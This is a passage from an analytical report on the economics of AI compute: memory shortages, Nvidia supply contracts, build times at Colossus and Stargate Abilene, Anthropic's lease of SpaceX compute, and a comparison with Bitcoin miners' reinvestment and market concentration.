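| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $682 |
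| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 227 million |

IDC's figures imply that phone buyers will spend about 13 percent more in 2027 than in 2025 but get 25 percent fewer phones. Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have little profit to absorb higher memory prices. IDC expects shipments of Android phones to fall 16 percent in 2027 and shipments of iPhones to fall only 3 percent.

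This is the clearest case so far of AI buyers outbidding someone for hardware. But the people who lost out were mostly buyers of cheap electronics, and several AI developers expanded at once. A developer gains compute when the whole industry buys memory that would have gone into phones, but its share of compute grows only if it gets more of that memory than its rivals do.

### Why factories take so long to respond

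Dwarkesh Patel calculated what a new chip factory could be worth to the AI industry. About $6 billion of building and equipment can produce the processors and memory for one gigawatt of AI hardware each year. If a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the factory's hardware would bring in over $1 trillion in the first five years. Even if half of this went to the other companies involved, the factory would have supported revenue about a hundred times its cost.

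Dylan Patel agreed that returns like this will make the industry expand, but thought the signal would take years to reach the last suppliers in the chain. The most advanced factories need ASML's machines, and ASML needs mirrors from the German optics company Carl Zeiss. Early in 2026, Zeiss did not expect to have to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. It now plans to reach that number by 2030, but Patel still considers it too low. A factory owner who orders more machines today has to wait for Zeiss to build more workshops.

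AI developers could in principle pay for the expansion themselves. Dwarkesh Patel asked why the leading developers would not give Zeiss $10 billion. Dylan Patel replied that somebody would have to do the same for every company in the supply chain, and that developers' revenue, in the hundreds of billions next year, would still be far below the roughly $2 trillion the whole industry would be investing. He did not expect it to happen within three years.

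Memory makers also have good reason to be cautious. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, and all three have been through gluts before. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year after phone and PC sales fell. A factory can take two and a half years or more to build, so one started in early 2027 might not open until mid-2029, and nobody knows what memory will sell for then.

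Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about three years. In December 2025, IDC thought it could last well into 2027. A year later, IDC expected no relief until the second half of 2028, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that it does not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools. *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects the shortage to last until about 2030. He said this the day SK Hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq, when the prospect of a long shortage would appeal to investors.

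The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the chip market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang 2026, *Sigmaintell*). If Sigmaintell is right, a factory started now would open during a slump. Huang's rule that no chip bottleneck lasts more than two or three years would barely hold if IDC's dates are correct, and would fail if SK Hynix's are.

Supply is still growing fast. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for its next financial year from 70 to about 75 percent, and part of that growth comes from selling more hardware (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Extra money from one developer can do little to speed up supply growth within a year or two.

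### Who gets scarce chips

Chip companies use long contracts to persuade memory makers to expand, and these contracts also determine who gets the output. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because it reserved memory. The July total equals almost three years of its production costs at the July rate. Shilov reports that the commitments had reached $390 billion by November. Nvidia's supply agreements now run to the end of the decade.

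Small buyers get whatever memory is left. The chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese company that assembles memory modules, said DRAM supplies to firms like his could fall by more than 70 percent in 2027. Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory and was raising another $124 million to buy more, according to Uko (2026) in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*. Stockpiling protects the company but worsens the shortage for other buyers.

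Huang resigned in November 2026, but contracts this long will limit how far his successor can change Nvidia's first-come, first-served policy. Nvidia also treats some customers better than others in ways that a list price does not reveal:

- Some large customers with good credit ratings can pay later. The average time Nvidia waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, which amounts to lending them roughly $16 billion more.
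- Some cloud companies get help in finding sites and power, and Nvidia will take a share of what their customers pay in rent.
- Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations at the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the site may hold only Nvidia's hardware.

A smaller developer willing to pay 20 percent more per chip could not easily match OpenAI's offer, which gives Nvidia a customer for two decades and keeps rival chips out of the building. Nvidia also has reason to avoid depending on the cloud giants, which design their own chips. The cloud giants' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from 59 to 55 percent in the year to July 2026, as sales to smaller clouds, AI companies, governments and other businesses grew faster.

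ASML also sells its chipmaking machines only to selected customers. Dylan Patel said that anyone with $400 million who could persuade ASML to sell them an advanced one should buy it, wait, and resell it for more than $1 billion. ASML evidently charges much less than the highest bidder would pay.

Long-term renters often get compute priced far below what it can earn, which Christiano allowed as an exception. Dylan Patel expects most compute to still rent for under $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders sign a customer before they borrow, so they agree on a price long before they can know what the finished hardware would rent for. The low prices go to developers that lenders trust to pay. High income helps persuade lenders, but so do a large cash reserve and a guarantee from Nvidia, which is how OpenAI can sign such contracts while losing money.

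### Unsold servers in December 2026

By early December, some prices were falling. The technology news site The Information described a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. It also reported, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that brokers had seen AI startups quietly trying to sublet servers.

*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month. It signed a long GPU rental contract while chips were scarce, and it has to keep paying even when it is not training a model. Rents on multi-year contracts were falling, though brokers still called the resale market small.

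Elon Musk said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, and were rising sharply for large, tightly connected ones, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Gavin Baker said companies looking for at least 1,024 connected GPUs could not find enough even at prices above November's. Both men gain if people believe this, since Musk's SpaceX rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. But their account fits the brokers' reports, which mostly concern startups, and the price changes in late November, when the B200's rent rose 4.7 percent in a week and the B300's fell 5.7 percent.

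Suppose a startup agreed to rent 1,000 GPUs for three years at $6 per GPU-hour, and the market rent then fell to $4. The startup would pay $52.6 million a year for hardware that now rents for $35 million. Subletting wouldn't avoid the $17.5 million annual loss, because a new tenant would pay only $4. A competitor signing today could rent 1,500 GPUs for what the startup pays for 1,000. A fall in prices therefore shifts compute share toward companies with cash and few old contracts.

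Large developers are partly protected if compute prices fall. Anthropic can leave most of its SpaceX contract at short notice, and cheaper short-term compute would lower its costs. It would still have to pay the agreed prices on its much larger long-term commitments, but those prices are well below recent short-term rents, so rents would have to fall a long way before the commitments became a burden.

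Nvidia may also have agreed to pay too much for its own supplies. As of July, it had committed to $88 billion of supply and capacity for its 2029 financial year, much of which falls in the half-year when IDC expects the memory shortage to ease. If its contracts fix the price and the market price has halved by then, Nvidia would overpay by $44 billion. That would be less than two months' operating income at its latest rate of profit. A startup with a few tens of millions of dollars a month in revenue could not survive for long after a mistake of the same relative size, and its servers would go back on the market while prices were still falling.

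## The time from payment to running chips at Colossus and Stargate Abilene

The wait for a building, power and cooling was just over four months at one American project and almost 16 months at another. xAI started work on Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, on April 24, 2024, and had 100,000 H100s running there by September 2. On May 31, 2024, crews began clearing land in Abilene, Texas, for what became the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion building program led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The first building there started running in late September 2025.

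These dates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. *Colossus 2* covers a second, larger Memphis site that xAI began in 2025. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infers a site's computing power from its visible cooling equipment, so the figures are approximate.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
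| Construction starts | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First chips running | August 2024 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| Wait for first chips | under 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Compute at that point (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 278,000 | 127,000 |
| Full capacity | July 2025 | February 2027 (projected) | November 2026 (estimated) |
| Wait for full capacity | 15 months | 24 months | 29 months |
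| Compute at full capacity (H100-equivalents) | 276,000 | 1.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Total cost | $12.9 billion | $58.0 billion | $31.2 billion |

Neither project seems to have waited for funding before starting work. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, a month after work began on Colossus in Memphis, and the site had cost about $5.3 billion by early September. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure in October 2024, more than four months after site clearing began. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

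### Why Memphis was fast

xAI did not have to put up a building. It moved into a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux, and so avoided most of the construction that took about a year in Abilene. In xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company says it was told the job would take 24 months and finished it in four. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the build at 122 days, and Epoch AI's dates give 131.

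Power usually takes longer to set up than the building, and xAI brought its own. Mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Substations, which connect a site to the electricity grid, came later, and the third was still not connected in September 2025. The permit for gas turbines at the site dates from July 2025, almost a year after chips started running there. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

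The chips were easier to get than in later years. The first 100,000 were H100s, which Nvidia was already making in large numbers. xAI then added more H100s, 50,000 of the newer H200s, and 30,000 of the still newer B200s.

Building Colossus so quickly caused problems. In autumn 2025, while xAI was replacing the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, the site's estimated compute fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents for several weeks. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI also had communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

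### Why Abilene took longer

Oracle delivered the first racks of chips to the Abilene campus in June 2025, about 13 months after work began on clearing the land, and the first building was fully running about three months later. Buildings 3 and 4 also took about 16 months each. A building that looks finished from above can still be months from use. Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment in January 2026, but Epoch AI thinks it started running only in May.

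A substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024 could supply 200 megawatts, enough for the first two buildings. The other six needed a much larger substation, which looked complete in July 2026. The developers also built a gas plant on the site. By September, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings.

Abilene started later than Colossus 1 and got better hardware. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of server power, at about $53,000 each. Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt, at about $31,000 each, which is 42 percent less. A developer that waits therefore gets more computing for its money, which makes up for some of the lost time. Abilene also added more compute per month of construction than Colossus 1, about 35,000 H100-equivalents against 18,000, because it was so much larger.

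### How typical these times are

Both projects fit the 1.25 to 5.5 years that Sytsma used for data center construction. Colossus 1 reached full capacity in 15 months, the lower limit, and Abilene took about 2.4 years. The range is for whole projects, so it doesn't cover the first chips in Memphis, which came far sooner.

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which xAI missed. The site's servers were drawing about 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June, so it probably passed a gigawatt, including cooling, about 15 months after construction began. Epoch AI had expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026, but it probably got there around November.

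Most of the other Stargate sites will take longer than Colossus or Abilene. Five of them started between mid-2025 and early 2026 and should be complete at the end of 2028, about three years later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At least three of the seven Stargate sites generate power from gas on site, which costs more but avoids the wait for a grid connection.

Larger projects are harder to power quickly. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, imagined the United States pooling its AI hardware into one project with 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need 7.4 gigawatts. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought the government could avoid that wait by giving the project gas plants already planned for 2027 and prioritizing its orders, but a company has no authority to do this.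 *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, and that a transmission line takes about ten.

### Why more income does not remove the wait

Money buys some speed: xAI paid for generators, batteries and temporary cooling that a builder willing to wait would not have needed. But a developer that doubles its budget mostly gets a second building, and each building still has to go through the same steps in order. Racks can't be installed before there is cooling or switched on before there is power. In Abilene, the later buildings took about as long as the first.

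The supply of these shortcuts is also limited. xAI rents most of its turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and Cleanview estimates that xAI's 1,140 megawatts make up 67 percent of Solaris's order book. A second developer that wanted to rent turbines would have to find another supplier or bid against xAI.

If Anthropic had used its income from the second quarter of 2026 to start a new site on July 1, the first chips would run in March 2027 at Colossus 2's pace and in November 2027 at Abilene's. Under the delay formula, a stock of hardware that earns back its price every year would grow 117 percent a year with a four-month wait and 66 percent with a 16-month wait.

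### Ordering years ahead

A developer can shorten the wait by signing for capacity before the money comes in. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is about eight times the size of Abilene. Anthropic has signed for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 and will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, according to Forlini.

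Anthropic also commits first to the parts of its dedicated data centers that take longest. It secures the buildings and power early and waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The early commitment covers only about a fifth of a data center's cost. If demand disappoints, Anthropic has a building that another tenant might want, and it hasn't bought chips that lose value each year.

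Compute ordered early can still arrive late. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its partners depend on borrowed money, and that without that financing "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Under one contract, Anthropic will lose $34.9 billion of compute if the cloud company Lambda does not secure a lease on a building. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might also put their own AI products first when compute is short.

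A company can also take over another's place in the queue. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

### Renting Colossus

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic expected access to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs within the month, while xAI had needed 15 months to build the same capacity. The site held about 1.4 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and transferring its use from one developer to another required no new chips.

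SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved its own training to Colossus 2, and it described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The technical problems that Bloomberg reported would have made Colossus 1 worth less to SpaceX than to a tenant that used it on its own. Anthropic planned to use the compute mostly to serve Claude subscribers, which does not require linking the site to others.

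By June the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, for about 325,000 GPUs in total. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If the roughly 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 are like the first ones installed there, Anthropic was renting about 520,000 H100-equivalents that had cost around $21 billion to install. The rent would cover that installation cost in about 17 months, not counting SpaceX's running costs.

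That is expensive, but the alternative was to have nothing for most of a year. The rented servers draw about 550 megawatts. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt, the highest figure Dylan Patel gave for Anthropic, they would bring in about $27 billion a year. Other costs took 27% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which would leave about $20 billion to pay rent of $15 billion. The servers probably bring in less than $27 billion, because subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use Claude, so the lease may do little more than break even. The lease would still keep customers who might otherwise have hit usage limits and switched to a rival.

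Either side could end the June agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term and that "we might need it back at some point". Ninety days is less time than xAI took to install its first 100,000 chips in an existing building. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic could replace the compute only with another lease or with hardware it had ordered long before.

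Anthropic then became more dependent on SpaceX and got somewhat better protection. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus. The rent will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, and could total $120.5 billion by 2029. That monthly rent is close to the $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest possible exit moved from November 2026 to April 2027.

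SpaceX also depends on the deal. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. In June, SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could "easily" find other tenants because compute was so scarce. That was probably true then, but a customer paying $3.1 billion a month would be harder to replace if rents were falling.

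Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX contract to be the first that Anthropic drops as its long-term capacity arrives. In November, Musk responded to reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027. He said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that later that month he said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts. As the seller, Musk has reason to talk up demand, though Anthropic did more than double the deal between June and October.

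### What delay does to a lead

Even the first chips at Colossus 1 took almost four months to start running, longer than the best model's lead over its closest rivals at the start of 2026. By the time a new site opens, rivals will usually have caught up and ordered their own hardware.

The wait helps a developer that ordered early, because nobody can match its hardware quickly. If a competitor had started its own campus when Stargate was announced in January 2025 and built at Abilene's pace, its first building would have opened in May 2026. By then, OpenAI already had about 510,000 H100-equivalents running at Abilene.

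That protection lasts only until someone builds faster. xAI started Colossus 2 nine months after work began in Abilene, and by October 2025 it had 278,000 H100-equivalents running there, about twice as many as Abilene. By June 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.1 million, still about twice as many as Abilene. According to Epoch AI, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook Colossus 1 as the largest AI data center in June 2025, less than ten months after xAI's first 100,000 chips were running, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that takes 16 months to open has to be planned at about five times the current record to be the largest when it opens.

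xAI built fastest but did not become the leading developer, because its own AI had too few customers to fill the hardware. It rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which had the customers but lacked the buildings. Anthropic's rivals can gain the same advantage by renting. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute, can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, and wants more. If Anthropic gave up its share of Colossus, Google could use those chips within weeks.

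## Bitcoin miners, who spent their income on more mining machines

AI developers have had large incomes to reinvest for only a few years. Bitcoin miners have spent their earnings on computing hardware since about 2010, through several booms and slumps. Their machines earn money without the miners having to find customers. The miners' history shows what happens when many owners reinvest in the same kind of hardware at once.

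Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners are the people and companies whose machines record its transactions in a public ledger, one batch, or *block*, at a time. To add a block, a machine has to guess numbers until one solves a puzzle. The miner who succeeds first collects newly created coins plus fees from the transactions. The Bitcoin software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks to keep the time per block at about ten minutes, however many machines are guessing.

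In July 2017 the Bitcoin mining reward was 12.5 coins a block, or 1,800 coins a day. Suppose 100 identical machines compete for those coins. A miner who owns 10 of them earns 180 coins a day. If the miner buys 10 more, the 20 machines earn 327 coins a day. The extra 147 come from the other miners, because each machine now earns 16.4 coins a day instead of 18.

### From home computers to specialized chips

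Taylor's (2017) history of mining hardware describes four kinds of machine. Miners began with the processors in ordinary computers, the best of which eventually made about 33 million guesses a second. Software for mining on graphics chips came out in September 2010, and reprogrammable chips called FPGAs followed in 2011. In January 2013, miners began using *application-specific integrated circuits* (ASICs), chips built only to mine.

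| Machine | Mining with this type began | Guesses per second | Price | Guesses per second per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics chip (AMD 7970) | 2010 | 675 million | $450 | 1.5 million |
| FPGA board | 2011 | 860 million | $1,060 | 0.8 million |
| Avalon ASIC machine | 2013 | 66 billion | $1,299 | 51 million |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | 2013 (later ASIC) | 13.5 trillion | $2,100 | 6,400 million |

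FPGAs gave less computing power per dollar than graphics chips but used up to five times less electricity. ASICs were so much better on both counts that they soon made every other machine unprofitable.

In February 2013 the Bitcoin network made about 25 trillion guesses a second. By July 2017 it made 6 million trillion, or 240,000 times as many. Over the same period, the rising price of Bitcoin increased the value of the coins miners received each day roughly 60-fold, from about $77,000 to $4.5 million. A given amount of computing power therefore earned about 4,000 times less in 2017 than in 2013. A miner who stopped buying machines in 2013 would soon have had almost no income.

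### Why early buyers could not keep their lead

For a few weeks in 2013, a mining machine could pay for itself even faster than the H100 that Shulman imagined, which would take just under two weeks. On January 30, Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, received the first ASIC machine delivered to a customer. It earned about 15 coins on its first day, and Bitcoin Magazine reported in mid-February that it had paid for itself in nine days.

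The maker, Avalon, soon collected more of this return. It sold a batch of 600 machines on February 2 for 75 coins each, then worth $1,600, and another on March 25 for the same number of coins, by then worth $5,500. Both sold out almost immediately. By late June the network had grown to about 150 trillion guesses a second, so an Avalon machine would have earned about 1.6 coins a day, roughly a tenth of what Garzik's earned on its first day.

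Late deliveries cost buyers much of a machine's earnings. Taylor calculates that, at Bitcoin's average growth in difficulty, a machine earns 57 percent of its lifetime coins in its first three months and 25 percent in the next three, so one that arrives six months late has lost about four fifths of its earnings. Large miners negotiated to receive the first machines from each new batch, which left other customers with the less profitable months.

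Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, took orders for ASIC machines in June 2012 and collected more than $250,000 on the first day. It planned to ship in November, but the chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign its machines. It took nearly a year to clear the backlog. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, explained in *On Mining* (Buterin, 2014) that makers commonly used such advance payments to develop their chips. The customers were in effect giving the maker an interest-free loan, and they also bore the cost of its delays.

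ASICMiner, founded by three Chinese entrepreneurs in 2012, raised about $160,000 from investors online and designed a chip. It planned to keep its machines rather than sell them, and to mine on its shareholders' behalf. This was close to a reinvestment loop with a technological lead, and ASICMiner was the first company to run ASICs on a large scale. But it had trouble expanding its data center and began selling hardware. *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up* (Aahzmundus, 2013), an enthusiast's rough tally, put the company's share of the network between 13 and 19 percent in July 2013.

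ASICMiner's shareholders did much better than its customers. In June 2013 Bitcoin Magazine warned that buyers of its small USB machines would quite likely recover less than half the price, because the network was growing fast, and suggested the company's shares might be a better bet. By October the shares were worth 40 times what the first investors had paid.

### Bitmain and the profit from selling machines

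Bitmain, a Beijing company founded in 2013, became the largest maker of mining machines, with about 75 percent of the market. Its revenue rose from $278 million in 2016 to $2.52 billion in 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO*. Almost all of its revenue came from selling machines. It also mined for itself and earned $199 million that way in 2017, 6.2 percent of all mining income.

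Those two figures imply that miners worldwide earned about $3.2 billion in 2017. Bitmain's revenue equaled almost 80 percent of that. Miners actually spent a smaller share of their income on its machines, because some of the machines mined other currencies and many earned most of their coins in 2018. Still, a large part of the money from mining clearly went to Bitmain, the main hardware supplier. The economists Prat and Walter (2021) likewise found that miners put a significant share of their rewards into equipment and kept limited income.

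Bitmain did less well than Nvidia has during the AI boom. Its gross margin fell from 54 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017 and 36 percent in the first half of 2018, according to Bitcoin Magazine, while Nvidia's has stayed near 75 percent. Early in 2018 Bitmain, expecting a boom, placed a large order with its manufacturers. Bitcoin's price then fell about 70 percent from its December peak, and miners stopped buying. The average price of a Bitmain machine fell from $1,333 to $992. Bitmain wrote down its unsold stock by $391 million and probably lost about $395 million in the second quarter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitmain seen posting Q2 loss in Hong Kong IPO filing*. Its application to sell shares in Hong Kong lapsed in March 2019, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019).

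By June 2021 demand had recovered so strongly that Bitmain had doubled its prices and was selling machines months before it could ship them. When coins rose in price, miners with machines already running gained at once, but those trying to expand had to pay more for machines and wait longer to get them.

### Why miners bought machines when they did

Prat and Walter's model explains miners' purchases by the income they could expect from mining. They first set it out in a working paper, *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018). They assume that anyone can buy a machine and start mining. If a unit of computing power earns more than it costs over its lifetime, new machines come in until the extra income disappears. Miners therefore buy only when earnings per unit reach a threshold, *P*, and their purchases then push earnings back down. The total computing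 power of the network on any day, *Q*, is either yesterday's total or the amount at which earnings equal the threshold, whichever is larger:

*Q* = max(yesterday's *Q*, *R*·*A*/*P*)

*R* is the dollar value of the reward for a block, and *A* is how much computing power a dollar buys relative to the starting date. Prat and Walter used Bitcoin's price and only two fitted numbers, the threshold and the rate at which machines improve. Their model closely matched the network's growth from April 2011 to January 2013 and from October 2014 to March 2017. In the later period, the cost of a unit of computing power roughly halved every year.

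A miner's past earnings do not appear in the formula. Someone who has made a fortune from mining and someone who has never mined buy machines at the same level of expected income. This is similar to the objection that outside finance makes an AI developer's past revenue unimportant.

The model assumes that all miners face the same costs, receive machines immediately, and never switch them off or resell them. Prat and Walter also left out the 20 months when miners were moving from graphics chips to ASICs, because machines improved too fast for the formula. During those months, a few buyers and makers had hardware that others could not get. The close fit is therefore good evidence about a mature market but weak evidence about one where a single company has a large technological lead.

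### How small differences in cost concentrate mining

Arnosti and Weinberg (2022), in *Bitcoin*, dropped the assumption of equal costs. In their model, miners choose how much computing power to run and divide a fixed reward in proportion to it. The break-even cost, *c\**, is the total reward divided by the total computing power. An extra unit of power brings its owner less than *c\**, because it takes some of its coins from the owner's own machines. A miner with a fraction *x* of the network gains only *c\**·(1 − *x*), and should therefore expand until that equals its own cost per unit, *c*. Its share is then

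*x* = 1 − *c*/*c\**

The leader in the market of 100 chips used the same rule to decide when to stop buying. Arnosti and Weinberg estimated that in October 2020 the break-even cost was $0.93 per billion billion guesses. A miner who paid $0.88 would have 5.4 percent of the network, and one who paid $0.83 would have 10.8 percent and make four times the profit. Small savings on electricity or cooling thus lead to large differences in size. But a majority is hard to get, since by the same formula a miner would need costs below half of the break-even level.

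*Bitcoin* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, also considered savings from buying in bulk. If a second machine costs 98.6 percent as much as the first, every miner who stays in business earns at least 1 percent of the rewards, so at most 100 can survive.

Arnosti and Weinberg also asked why anyone would sell a machine that makes money. They found that the maker with the cheapest hardware normally sells to its competitors, even if it mines too. It can't charge more than it would cost the next-best maker to produce an equivalent machine, or that maker would take the sale. Bitmain's behavior fits this account, since its share of mining income fell from 9.6 percent in 2016 to 6.2 percent in 2017, while its total revenue rose ninefold.

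The main weakness of this model is its assumption that a miner can add unlimited computing power at the same cost per unit. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, instead limited each miner's capacity, because a mining site has a contract for a fixed amount of cheap electricity. The miners with the lowest costs then fill their sites and cannot take the rest of the market, which leaves room for smaller miners. They also found that Bitcoin's total computing power grew less than in proportion to the reward, which is consistent with such limits.

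### Races to build better machines

This research first reached the opposite conclusion. *Pitfalls of Bitcoin's Proof-of-Work* (Capponi and Alsabah, 2019) models companies that spend money on research to lower their mining costs and then compete for a fixed reward. Every company invests, and because the reward is fixed, they all earn less profit than if they had agreed to do no research. Companies that start with lower costs gain more from research and invest more, which widens their lead. With ten companies in the market, any company whose costs are more than about 11 percent above the average has to leave.

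In that model, each company keeps the improvements it pays for, as a miner that designs its own chips would. In the 2021 version, miners buy their machines from separate makers. Those with the oldest and least efficient machines then gain most from an upgrade, so investment helps small miners catch up. The published version, *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, adds an exception for when large miners are much better at getting new hardware. That exception probably matters in practice, since large miners negotiated for the first deliveries.

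AI developers buy similar chips from the same few suppliers, which helps those behind to catch up, but they write their own software and do not sell it to rivals. Capponi and Alsabah also found that when research leaks to competitors, as it does when one AI model is trained on another's answers, companies do less research and make more profit.

### Pools that held a majority, and owners that did not

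A majority share is worth far more in Bitcoin mining than in most markets. The network accepts whichever version of the ledger has the most computing work behind it, so a miner with more than half of the computing power could ignore every block that others produce, collect all the new coins, and reverse its own payments. Miners therefore had a strong reason to seek a majority, though using it in these ways would probably have destroyed much of the currency's value.

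Some mining pools have reached a majority of the network's computing power. A pool is a group of miners who share their rewards to get small, regular payments instead of rare large ones. In Buterin's 2014 example, a machine with one hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power had only about a 16 percent chance of ever winning a block by itself if the network kept doubling every three months. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into the blocks, but the members own the machines.

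Deepbit, a mining pool, passed half of the network's computing power in 2011. GHash.io did the same in June 2014 and held 51 percent for 12 hours, according to Cornell University researchers cited by SiliconANGLE (2014). *Bitcoin* (Garratt and Hayes, 2014) also describes the pool's majority as brief. GHash.io told Vice that the computing power was spread among its users and did not belong to the company. Buterin reported that a related firm, CEX.io, controlled about a quarter of the pool, which would have been about 13 percent of the network. Alarmed members moved their machines elsewhere, and within days the pool's share fell to 35 percent.

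No single owner of mining machines is known to have held a majority of Bitcoin's computing power since its earliest days, when its inventor was one of very few miners. Ownership is hard to trace, so a hidden majority is possible but unlikely. Arnosti and Weinberg cite studies from 2017 and 2018 that put most of the computing power in the hands of 8 to 11 large miners. Bitmain came closest to combining control through owning machines with control through running mining pools. In 2018 its two pools directed about 37 percent of the network's computing power, several times what its own machines could have supplied.

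### Miners that borrowed in 2021

Bitcoin miners had record revenue in 2021, according to a report by the mining-services company Luxor (2022). Bitcoin's price was rising, and China banned mining, which took many competing machines offline. Large American miners borrowed to buy more machines, often using the machines as collateral.

Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value. The network's computing power kept growing, partly because miners were still receiving machines they had ordered during the boom. Suppose a miner's machines bring in $10 million a month and use $3 million of electricity. If the coin price falls by three quarters, income drops to $2.5 million, which is less than the electricity bill, even before network growth reduces the miner's share of new coins. A miner without debt can switch the machines off and wait, but one that borrowed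 still has to make its payments, and the machines it could sell have lost most of their value too.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. Argo Blockchain avoided bankruptcy that month by selling its main site in Texas to the financial company Galaxy Digital. Miners with cash could buy machines cheaply from those who had to sell, just as AI developers with cash and few old contracts gain when chip rents fall.

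### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mining is a harsher business than AI because adding machines never creates more coins. The difference may be small in the short run, because Demirer and colleagues' estimate of demand implies that producing more of the same AI work hardly raises sellers' total revenue.

The larger difference is that a better AI model can do jobs that customers would not have paid an older one to do, which is how revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI grew many times over in two years. A mining chip from 2017 does the same job as one from 2013, only faster. Any miner could also buy the newer chip, while an AI model stays with the developer that trained it.

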